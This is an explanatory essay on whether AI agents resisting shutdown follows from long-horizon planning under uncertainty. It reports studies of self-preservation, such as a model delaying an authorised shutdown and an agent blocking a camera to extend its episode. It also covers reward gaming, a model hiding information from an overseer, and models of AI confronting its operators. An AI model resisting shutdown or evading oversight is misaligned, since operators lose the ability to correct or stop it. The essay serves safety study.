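# Does self-preservation follow from long-horizon planning under uncertainty?

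## The claim and the terms it needs

In research on artificial agents, self-preservation means behaviour by which an agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement or modification. An old argument in AI safety holds that a capable agent will behave this way almost regardless of the job its designers gave it. According to this argument, the agent needs a goal that lies partly in the future, an understanding that it can do nothing for that goal once it is off, and some way of interfering, but it does not need to fear death or be told to survive. Uncertainty gives the agent another reason to stay on, because it can only act on information that arrives later if it is still running.

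Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) describe a mild case in *ShutdownMod*, where they asked AI agents to stop in the middle of long tasks. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, confirmed from the request's digital signature that it came from the authorised operator, but put off the shutdown anyway. Its stated reason was that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Non-compliance of any kind was rare (between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses in the study's three settings), and the stated reason may not be what drove the model. Still, the reason resembles the old argument, because some work remained and stopping would have left it unfinished. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found self-preservation in 26.4% of test episodes across 15 models, but they define it by what the agent does and make no claim about intent.

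### Where the argument came from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection. He defined drives as tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so it rates any action that lets someone turn it off very low and "will act strongly to try and prevent that". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, added that the same reasoning applies to almost any simple goal, except for a few "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off.

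The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a general thesis. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, people don't have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves many human goals. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make success more likely by continuing to exist, which gives it an instrumental reason to survive. Bostrom therefore argued that agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would still care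 about it "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supplied the best-known version of the claim. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), he imagined a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, because a dead machine cannot achieve its purpose. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, contrasts his slogan, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", with the opposite intuition that an AI has no reason to resist the off switch unless somebody programs it to have one.

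These statements differ in strength. Bostrom claims there is a reason with some weight for self-preservation, Russell claims there is a strong incentive for it, and Omohundro, at least in the lecture, predicts what the robot will do.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent must repair ten faults in a program, one a day. On the first morning, it reads in a log that its operator may switch it off permanently that evening. It estimates the chance at one half and expects no further interruption if it is still running after that evening. It can spend the day repairing the first fault, or it can disable the shutdown command and lose that day's repair.

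A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes. Here each repaired fault counts 1 and nothing else counts at all. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

- Working: one certain repair plus an even chance of nine more, or 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5.
- Blocking the shutdown: no repair today and nine afterwards, or 9.

An agent that maximises expected utility blocks the shutdown, although survival appears nowhere in its utility function.

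Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the world is in some state (the morning of day three, running, eight faults left), the agent acts and collects a reward, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The utility is the sum of the rewards. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in every state it may reach, such as "block on the first day, then work". Policies matter here because blocking earns nothing on the day itself, so its whole value comes from what the agent will do with the days it gains.

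The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts outcomes. If it counts only the first day, working scores 1 and blocking scores 0, so the agent works. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards more gradually by multiplying a reward *t* days ahead by γ to the power *t*. At γ = 0.9, the later nine repairs are worth about 5.5 today, and the agent still blocks, since blocking scores about 5.5 and working about 3.8. At γ = 0.5, those repairs are worth only about 1, so the agent works, for a score of about 1.5 instead of 1.

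The agent makes these calculations using its world model, its representation of how the world responds to its acts. The agent blocks because this model contains an "off" state, in which no repairs happen, and an act that keeps the agent out of that state. If the off state were removed from the model, the same agent with the same goal would expect ten repairs from working and nine from blocking, so it would work. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gives a real example, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them. He adds that saying such a system "knows" or "wants" something is shorthand for how it acts.

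### Four kinds of uncertainty

The agent in the example knows how its world works but not what will happen this evening. This is uncertainty about outcomes within a known model, and expected utility handles it by averaging over the possible outcomes.

Suppose instead that the agent cannot tell whether the command ends its run for good or restarts it the next morning, so it is unsure which of two world models is true. If it gives each even odds, it can average again: working is worth 5.5 under one model and 10 under the other, so 7.75 overall, and blocking is still worth 9. For a single choice, then, the agent can treat model uncertainty like any other gamble. Over time the two differ, because evidence can settle which model is right. A log of another agent coming back the morning after the same command would be strong evidence for the restart model, whereas no amount of study reveals how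 a fair coin will land. The word "state" can mislead here because, as Thornley points out, decision theorists use it for a way the world might be for all the agent knows, while in a Markov decision process it means the condition of the environment at one moment.

An agent may also be unsure of its own objective. The program's owner may want these faults repaired, or other software may rely on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can ignore this uncertainty if it can learn nothing more about its objective. If a repair is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, the agent behaves exactly as if it were worth 1 for certain. But an operator who reaches for the off switch may be giving the agent information about its objective, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their case for a more compliant agent on this possibility.

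Finally, the agent may have an incomplete world model, which leaves out some possibilities entirely. For example, the owner might withdraw the whole program on the fifth day, making the remaining repairs pointless. If none of the agent's models include this event, the agent gives it no probability, not even a small one, so averaging can't take it into account. The agent can still be fully confident in its calculations.

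### What counts as resisting shutdown

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as that of designing agents that meet three conditions:

1. They shut down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. They do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. They otherwise pursue goals competently.

An agent resists shutdown if it breaks the first condition, or if it breaks the second by trying to prevent the press. Kimi K3 broke the first when it received a valid request and carried on. The agent in the worked example tries to prevent the press. Thornley makes this precise with a choice between three acts. If the agent chooses Leave, the button is pressed with probability *g*. Prevent lowers that probability to *f*, and Cause raises it to *h*. An agent is "shutdown-averse" in that situation if it would reliably choose Prevent. For the fault-repairing agent, *g* is one half and *f* is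 zero.

The third condition is there because an agent that does nothing would pass the first two, and developers who can build only useless shutdownable agents may decide to build useful ones that resist shutdown. The ban on causing a press is there because an agent that would gain from shutdown might do harm to get its operators to press the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raise this danger in *Corrigibility*.

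Their own standard is broader. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. An agent could fully meet Thornley's definition and still neither repair nor report a cut wire in its shutdown button. Thornley's narrower definition suits the question here because the basic argument is about whether an agent stays on.

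### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses whatever maximises its expected long-run utility.
2. Much of that utility lies after the moment at which shutdown would come.
3. Staying on lets the agent learn more and choose later.
4. So for most goals, being on is worth more to the agent than being off.
5. The agent has affordable means of affecting whether shutdown happens.
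6. Therefore it will resist shutdown.

Each step depends on an assumption. Premise 1 assumes that one stable utility function describes what the agent does. Omohundro defends this by pointing to the losses agents suffer without one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and others can exploit the pattern, so a system that can rewrite itself has reason to remove such preferences. Bostrom points out a limit to this kind of argument in the parallel case of incoherent beliefs. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by staying a bit incoherent.

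Premise 2 assumes a long enough horizon and a goal that is still unfinished when shutdown comes. It also assumes that achieving the goal depends on the agent itself continuing to run. If a replacement would repair the other nine faults just as well, and the goal is only that somebody repairs them, the agent in the example expects ten repairs from working, whatever its operator does. Bostrom makes the related point that the survival of one particular running program may matter little to software that can copy itself, so long as something with the same goals carries on.

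Premise 3 needs future information that could change a decision. In the standard model, as Bostrom explains, the value of information is the difference between how well the agent can expect to do with it and without it. That value is never negative, but it is zero for facts that would not change any choice. An agent with one method and a fixed list of faults has no useful information to wait for. If it could find out tomorrow which of two methods works faster, staying on would be worth more than the nine repairs it can already foresee.

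The word "most" in step 4 requires a way of counting goals. Soares and colleagues write that "for almost any utility function" an agent has incentives to prevent its shutdown, because it can score higher if it keeps operating. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Examples therefore cannot settle which act most goals favour, so several researchers have turned to theorems that count reward functions.

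Premise 5 requires the agent to represent the shutdown, find a way to interfere with it, and expect to lose little by interfering. Soares and colleagues accept that a simple program will stop at the press of a button, but they see a problem when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating its programmers or building successors with no button. Even for a capable agent, the conclusion fails if the agent would lose too much by interfering. If it lost the value of five repairs instead of one by blocking the command, blocking would yield 5 and working would yield 5.5, so the agent would leave the command alone.

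### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Philosophers have objected most to the move from step 4 to step 6. Even if survival would be useful to an agent, given its goals and circumstances, whether the agent will pursue it also depends on everything it would have to give up. Gallow uses money as an example. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example that doesn't depend on time or risk. Money would further many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

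Both examples carry over to shutdown. Gallow's concerns what a means sacrifices, as with the five lost repairs, and Thorstad's concerns competing goals. Suppose the fault-repairing agent also cares about respecting its operator's decisions and counts a breach as equal to losing five repairs. Blocking now scores 9 − 5 = 4, below the 5.5 for working, even though staying on is as useful for repairing faults as before. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that the argument must consider an agent's whole set of goals and their weights, because a means that serves one goal may damage another.

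One reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and protect itself with such small drawbacks that they would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small has already assumed something about its desires. He is right that nobody can infer those desires from its intelligence. But the reply still has some force for agents with a single overriding goal, like the robot that cares only about coffee, because they can use any spare effort to defend that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, says that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", which is fair to both sides.

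Thornley proves a theorem that closes part of the gap between usefulness and pursuit. It concerns an agent choosing between Leave, Prevent and Cause when these differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed. Given some conditions on its preferences, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably choose Prevent. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button, so the theorem does not cover an agent that minds tampering. Usefulness does lead to pursuit when interference has no drawbacks and the agent is indifferent to interfering.

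## How the planning horizon changes the value of staying on

Thornley's theorem applies when an agent loses nothing by interfering with its shutdown. Usually the agent would lose something, even if only the time it spends on the attempt. Whether it resists then depends on how much reward it expects to collect by staying on, and therefore on how far ahead it plans.

### What an agent would pay to stay on

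Suppose an agent earns a reward of *r* at every step while it runs and *s* at every step after it is shut down, where *s* is zero if nothing it values happens without it. Its operators may shut it down permanently before the next step, with probability *p* if it doesn't resist and *q* if it does. Resisting reduces its reward in the current step by *c*.

A reward of 1 at every later step is worth γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). Being on instead of off is therefore worth γ(*r* − *s*)/(1 − γ). Resisting makes this outcome more likely by *p* − *q*, so the agent resists when

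(*p* − *q*) · γ(*r* − *s*)/(1 − γ) > *c*

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step while on and nothing while off, and that resisting cuts the chance of shutdown by 0.5 but reduces its reward by 10. At γ = 0.9, the expected gain from resisting is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the agent complies. At γ = 0.99, the gain is 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, so it resists. The agent switches from complying to resisting at a γ of about 0.952. The gain grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so an agent that hardly discounts future reward would give up almost any finite amount of reward to resist.

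The inequality has no term for survival, only for reward from the task. Any agent with *r* above *s* therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent its shutdown, because staying on earns it more of whatever it does value. *Existential Indifference* (2026), which argues that an aligned superintelligence must not be built to preserve itself, overlooks this when it claims that an agent whose utility function gives no weight to its own survival has "no instrumental basis" for resisting shutdown or blackmailing anyone to prevent it.

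The agent may also expect its run to end for reasons it can't influence, such as a hardware failure. Suppose it knows that the chance of this is 10% at every step. A reward several steps away then arrives only if the agent gets through each of those steps, so its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The gain falls from 49.5 to about 4.1, and the agent complies. Even an agent that didn't discount at all would gain only 4.5. (An agent that is unsure of the chance faces a different calculation.)

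A risk has the opposite effect if the agent can remove it, because a higher risk then makes removing it more attractive. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an artificial general intelligence whose operators may shut it down at any step, and which can end that risk permanently through a single act of "confrontation". The effective discount factor for a cooperative agent again combines γ with the chance of surviving each step. At γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, the agent does better by confronting if the penalty for doing so is less than about 49 steps' reward. At γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is about 3.7 steps' reward. At γ = 0.5, the agent would not confront its operators even with a 50% risk and no penalty, because confrontation uses up a step in which it could have earned a reward.

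Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a capable and far-sighted system will confront its operators by default. This follows partly because, in his model, confrontation always succeeds and the reward afterwards never ends. An agent can plan very far ahead even when confrontation can fail and the reward eventually ends.

In a task with a fixed end, if 20 steps remain after the current one and the agent doesn't discount, being on is worth 20. Half of that is 10, which equals what the agent would lose by resisting shutdown, so it is indifferent. It would resist with 21 steps left and comply with 19.

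### The zero point of reward

In these examples the agent gets zero reward once it is off. This is often just a convention, because the software that computes the reward stops when the run ends. The convention can determine whether an agent avoids or seeks shutdown.

An agent might lose 0.2 in reward at every step it runs, perhaps because its designers penalise delay, and get zero once off. At γ = 0.99, it would give up as much as 9.9 in reward to raise its chance of shutdown by 0.5. If its designers add 1 to every reward it gets while running but leave the task unchanged, it earns 0.8 per step. Cutting its chance of shutdown by 0.5 is then worth 39.6, so it would give up 10 to stay on.

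If every run lasted exactly 100 steps, the same addition of 1 per step would raise every policy's undiscounted total by 100 without changing their order. It would also make no difference if the agent received it while off as well. The addition matters only when the agent can affect how long it runs, because policies that keep it running longer then gain more reward from it.

Researchers who train small agents know this problem mostly as a nuisance. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair of three-state environments that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent should keep going until time runs out if every step gives a reward of +1, and end the episode as early as it can if every step gives −1. An algorithm that assigns every state a negative reward, regardless of the true reward, does well on the −1 version by coincidence and poorly on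 the +1 version.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in agents that learned their rewards by imitating demonstrations. Agents with only positive rewards failed to learn the task in any of the environments and always ran to the time limit. Agents with only negative rewards did better when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, theirs were short but they succeeded less often. In simulated movement control, many researchers add an "alive bonus", a reward for each step before the episode ends. Without it, a controller that receives only penalties may drive a pendulum straight to termination to stop them, as *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) illustrates.

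These agents have at most a crude representation of shutdown, so their behaviour is weak evidence about more capable agents. It does show that a training signal can favour longer or shorter runs without anyone intending it.

Human feedback may not settle the matter either. When people compare two clips of behaviour of the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so their choices don't reveal the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that, for one kind of learned reward, this arbitrary constant can change whether ending the task is desirable. One of its remedies is to treat the time after termination as an endless series of steps with zero reward. This gives the learning process a fixed reference point, but designers must still decide whether zero is the right value for being off.

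### Long plans and long goals

"Long-horizon" can describe an agent that makes long plans or an agent whose goals extend far into the future. An agent might plan for months to deliver a bridge design and not care what happens afterwards. Another might care about a room's temperature in every future hour but need no plan beyond turning on the heating when it gets cold.

Suppose the bridge agent earns a reward of 100 for delivery and nothing for anything else. With γ = 0.99 and the same cost and probabilities as before, resisting a shutdown 200 steps before delivery gains 6.7, so the agent complies. Resisting gains 18.3 at 100 steps and 49.5 just before delivery, so the agent resists at both points. After delivery, resisting gains nothing. The incentive to resist therefore grows as delivery approaches and then disappears, whereas an agent that earns reward at every step of a fixed task has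 slightly less to lose after each step. Kimi K3 put off a shutdown when its fix was complete but unsubmitted, which is the point where this incentive is strongest, though that doesn't show the incentive caused the delay.

A long plan leaves more time for a shutdown request to arrive before the work is finished, but it gives the agent no reason to stay on after the goal has ended.

### Four kinds of goal

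The argument's second premise was that much of the agent's utility comes after shutdown. How well this holds depends on the goal.

Once a task is finished, *r* equals *s*, so the agent gains nothing by resisting, and even a tiny penalty for resisting makes it comply. Doubt about whether the task is finished changes this only slightly. If the bridge agent thought there was a 1% chance that its delivery had failed and it could still fix it, it would gain about 0.5 by resisting, far less than the penalty of 10.

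A badly chosen reward is a more serious problem, because it can stop the agent from finishing at all. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward *M*. It then has to wait a long time before it can try again. If the reward function mistakenly credits the intermediate state with just *M*/20, the agent does best by staying there forever. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mistake, because people choose things partly for what they lead to. By the same logic, an agent rewarded for progress may never reach the point at which it would lose nothing by being shut down.

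With a deadline, the incentive to stay on shrinks over time. In the 20-step task, the gain from resisting falls by 0.5 with each step. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can have an unwelcome side effect in agents that have a fixed number of steps and must stop early if their budget runs out. An agent with many steps left may play safe to survive, but near the end it has less reason to, because it has little future reward to protect.

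In one example, an assistant has a single answer left to give and a budget of 10. A moderate answer has an expected reward of 7, while an extreme answer has an expected reward of only 4.5 because it carries a 5% chance of losing 100. But the assistant can't lose more than its remaining 10, so it values the extreme answer at 9 and the moderate one at 8. It therefore picks the extreme answer, and the people it works for bear any further loss. So although a deadline removes a reason to resist shutdown, it can also make an assistant less careful.

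If a successor can complete the goal, *s* is whatever the successor achieves. At γ = 0.99, an agent that expects its successor to be 90% as productive gains only 4.95 by resisting, so it complies. If it expects 50%, it gains 24.75 and resists. The dividing line is at about 80%, and an agent that expects its successor to be better than itself has a reason to speed up its own replacement. Because the decision depends on the agent's estimate, an agent that underrates its successor may resist even when handing over would better serve its goal. One of the eight pressures that Zhang and colleagues vary in their tests is the chance that the work will fail without the agent. The wording of the goal also affects *s*. If the reward counts only the faults that this particular agent repairs, *s* is zero however good the successor is.

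If the goal is to maintain something forever, such as a safe water level in a reservoir, there is no last step, so the gain from staying on doesn't shrink over time. At γ = 0.999, the gain is 499.5 if the work stops without the agent. Even if a successor would do the job 97% as well, the 3% difference is worth about 15 in total, which is more than the agent loses by resisting. The old argument is strongest here, where the goal is endless and the agent expects to do the job better than its replacement. But even for this agent, a known risk of ending anyway limits the gain, and an equally good successor removes it.

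### Designs that shorten the horizon

One response is to give agents only goals that end soon. An episodic objective counts reward within one task, or episode, and ignores everything afterwards. A myopic objective counts only the next step or the next few. At γ = 0 the gain from resisting is zero, so the agent will not give up any reward to stay on. Lowering γ to a value above zero only reduces how much reward the agent will give up. The agent that complied at γ = 0.9, when resisting meant losing 10 units of reward, would resist if it meant losing 4.

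Shortening the horizon also makes the agent less useful, because resisting shutdown has the same form as an ordinary investment. To resist, the agent gives up 10 now for an average of 0.5 at every later step. If it refuses this trade at γ = 0.9, it will also refuse to spend ten steps writing tests that would let it repair an extra half a fault per step from then on. When the two trades have the same losses and gains, no discount factor will make the agent write the tests but not resist shutdown.

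Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to separate useful foresight from resistance to shutdown. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer rather than from the agent's pursuit of future reward, and the overseer can approve of writing tests and disapprove of disabling a shutdown command.

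"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" presents a method for preventing reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, but one of its experiments comes close to shutdown resistance. In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with a box, which kept the episode running and let it score twice. The fully myopic agent, with accurate approval from the overseer, pushed in one box as intended.

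Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, under their method, an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. This result covers shutdown, because whether the agent is still running at the next step is part of a later state. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action, for example by making a harmful step look useful.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the method to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, because the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Their example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a mistake. They don't recommend the method for current systems because they think monitoring is enough for now.

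Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced perfect approval with a learned model of it. In the results released with the original work, an ordinary agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while an agent with perfect approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent never blocked the camera either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the failures to too little training. So we can't tell from this experiment how much usefulness a well-trained agent would lose.

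Thorstad objects to agents that have no preference about how long they run. He argues that longer runs are often worth wanting because an agent can use them to do more good, and he calls the performance lost when an agent doesn't want them a "safety tax".

### Whether long tasks bring the incentive back

Critics of short horizons can reply that people want agents for long tasks, which bring back the incentive to resist shutdown. They are right about episodic objectives. With 2,000 steps left in an undiscounted episode, the agent gains 1,000 by resisting, a hundred times the cost in the example. An episodic objective guarantees only that the incentive ends with the episode.

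The reply is partly right about myopic training with approval. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the agent's horizon in the camera experiment, the agent blocked the camera more often. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, although they could still find a setting that gave good performance without any blocking. In principle, an overseer with good enough judgement can therefore direct a long task while the agent looks only one step ahead.

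Whether myopic training works depends on how the overseer arrives at that judgement. In another experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The training data rewarded decisions that took nationality into account. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. Approval based on results brought back the incentive that myopic training was meant to remove. The same could happen with shutdown if an overseer rewarded whatever got the most work done, since an agent that kept itself running would often get more done.

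The goals an agent ends up with can also differ from the reward used in training. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether training on long episodes produces goals that reach beyond the episode. Training does not directly encourage such goals, and it penalises them whenever they lead the model to give up reward within the episode. This holds whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year, unless the model behaves well in training for strategic reasons. The paper still considers long episodes somewhat more likely to produce such goals, because the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. It presents this as an intuition, not a result. If the intuition is right, an agent trained on month-long projects could go on resisting shutdown after its project was over, even though its training never rewarded anything that happened later.

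## When uncertainty about the future makes shutdown costly

The calculations so far assigned a known value to each step the agent runs and left out what it might learn by staying on. Long before anyone wrote about the shutdown problem, economists analysed decisions about forests and wilderness in which waiting to learn more had value.

### The value of deciding later

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop wilderness if nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. They showed that the chance to learn more gives preservation an extra value, because development is permanent and leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces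 each uncertain benefit with its expected value will choose the irreversible act too often, even if they don't mind risk. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

The mathematics behind this is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Suppose an agent can make a free observation before it chooses an act. For each act *j* and each possible result *k*, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of that result times the expected utility of the act given the result. An agent that chooses without looking must pick one act for all results, so the best it can do is

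max over *j* of [the sum over *k* of *f*(*j*, *k*)]

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, which gives it

the sum over *k* of [max over *j* of *f*(*j*, *k*)]

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because an agent that has looked can still ignore what it saw. The two are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar theorem in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a version for repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved the general result in 1954.

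*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose between sets of options now and pick one item from the chosen set later. Someone with a preference for flexibility thinks a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and may think two sets combined are better than either alone. The extra options are useful only to someone who is unsure what they will choose, because a person who already knew which item they would pick would be just as well off with whichever set contained it.

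In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival. Each plan open to an agent leads to a "lottery", a set of outcomes with their probabilities. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, survival keeps that option open and usually adds others. Tarsney shows that an agent may therefore accept some loss or risk to survive. Free information works the same way, because an informed agent can still do whatever it would have done uninformed.

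Tarsney says that the argument about survival needs "a modicum of idealization". I put more weight on this than he does, because an agent that is running but idle may occupy the servers, or the job, that its operators would have given to a replacement. Shutting down can then lead to an outcome that the agent values and can't get by staying on and doing nothing.

### Two models and a test

Suppose a server keeps crashing, and an agent thinks faulty memory and faulty software are equally likely causes. It has time to either replace the memory or rewrite the software, but not both. A repair is worth 10 if it fixes the actual cause and nothing otherwise. If the operators shut the agent down for good, a technician takes over, which is worth 6.

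Without more information, either repair has an expected value of 5, so the agent accepts shutdown. Now suppose it can first run a test that identifies the cause correctly with probability *a*. It makes whichever repair the test points to, and staying on is worth 10*a*. Once *a* exceeds 0.6, the agent prefers to stay on. With a test that is right 80% of the time, staying on is worth 8, and the agent would give up as much as 2 to prevent its shutdown. (An agent that judged each act by its worst outcome would still accept shutdown unless the test were perfect.)

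A test that is right 55% of the time has some value to a running agent, but not enough to make it prefer staying on to shutting down. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two measures of value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker has kept the option open. The option value used in investment theory is the net value of keeping the option open when learning is possible. With the 80% test, learning is worth 3 to the agent if it stays on (8 instead of 5), but staying on is worth only 2 more than shutdown (8 instead of 6), and this smaller difference determines how hard the agent would resist.

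The agent may also be able to wait and let the technician take over later. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of revealing the cause for certain and otherwise reveals nothing. If the technician must take over now or never, staying on is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the agent accepts shutdown. If the technician can still take over after the test, staying on is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the agent prefers to wait.

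This agent assigns no penalty to being off and stays on only to run one more test, but after an inconclusive result it faces the same choice again. If it can repeat the test any number of times with independent results, and each attempt reduces its payoff by 0.1, its best policy is to continue until it finds the cause, which takes ten attempts on average. Staying on is then worth 9. So an agent that would accept shutdown after an inconclusive test if no more tests were available may keep postponing shutdown when it can always run another test.

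### What can remove the incentive

Waiting for an answer is worthwhile only if it comes soon enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying on for a perfect test whose result is four steps away is worth about 6.6, so the agent prefers it to an immediate handover worth 6. If the result is five steps away, staying on is worth about 5.9, and the agent accepts shutdown.

The agent must also be able to act on the test's answer. If the operators have already decided to replace the memory, even a perfect test adds nothing. The agent loses its reason to stay on if a technician can run the same test or an equally good successor can take over, because handing over is then worth at least 10*a* too.

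Shutdown must also be hard to reverse. Suppose the operators only want to pause the agent for one step, and nothing gets worse in the meantime. At γ = 0.99, the pause reduces the value of the 80% test and the repair from 8 to 7.92. The agent would give up at most 0.08 to prevent it, compared with 2 to prevent a permanent shutdown. But this holds only if the agent believes that the operators will restart it. If they often broke their promise to do so, most of the incentive to prevent the pause would return.

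Good's theorem also assumes that looking at evidence changes only what the agent knows. Gallow gives an example where this fails. Predictors who are never wrong analyse an agent's program to predict whether it will later hand them one paperclip. If they predict that it will, they give it 100 paperclips in advance. An agent that learns the prediction has no reason to hand over a paperclip, because doing so can't change whether it received the 100. The predictors foresee this and give it nothing.

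In Gallow's example, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. If it does, and it chooses acts by what they are evidence for, it will then hand over one more paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it received the 100. It ends up with 9 instead of none. An agent that could make a plan and stick to it would end up with 99. The case is contrived, but it is less far-fetched for software than for people, because operators can inspect an agent's program.

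### When shutdown keeps the options open

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, going ahead is irreversible. An agent's work can also be irreversible, and the value of learning then favours shutdown.

Suppose an agent is moving an archive to a new system when an error appears. The agent thinks the error is equally likely to be a false alarm or a sign of a fault in its method that would permanently destroy records. Today's work is worth 2. If the alarm is false, the rest of the job is worth another 10, but if the fault is real, carrying on causes a lasting loss of 10. The operators want to pause the agent for a day.

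- Carrying on is worth 2 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 2.
- Pausing is worth 0 if nobody learns anything, because resuming tomorrow would be as likely to lose 10 as to gain it.
- Pausing is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 if the operators find out which it is and restart the agent only after a false alarm.

Without learning, the agent carries on. With it, the agent accepts the pause. If the operators' check is right with probability *a*, pausing is worth 10*a* − 5, which exceeds 2 once *a* is above 0.7. The agent can be off throughout, since the operators do the learning. (It might also be unsure whether they want the archive moved at all, in which case their request would itself be informative.)

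This result depends on the agent counting the lost records as a loss. An agent rewarded only for the number of files moved would have no reason to stop. The result also depends on the agent trusting that it will be restarted after a false alarm. Even if the check is perfect, the agent will carry on if it thinks the chance of that restart is below 40%, because pausing is then worth less than 2.

Uncertainty therefore favours whichever act is easier to undo, whether or not that is staying on. If shutdown is permanent and running also risks permanent harm, neither choice has an automatic advantage, and the agent has to compare the two losses.

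### Graded choices and the limits of flexibility

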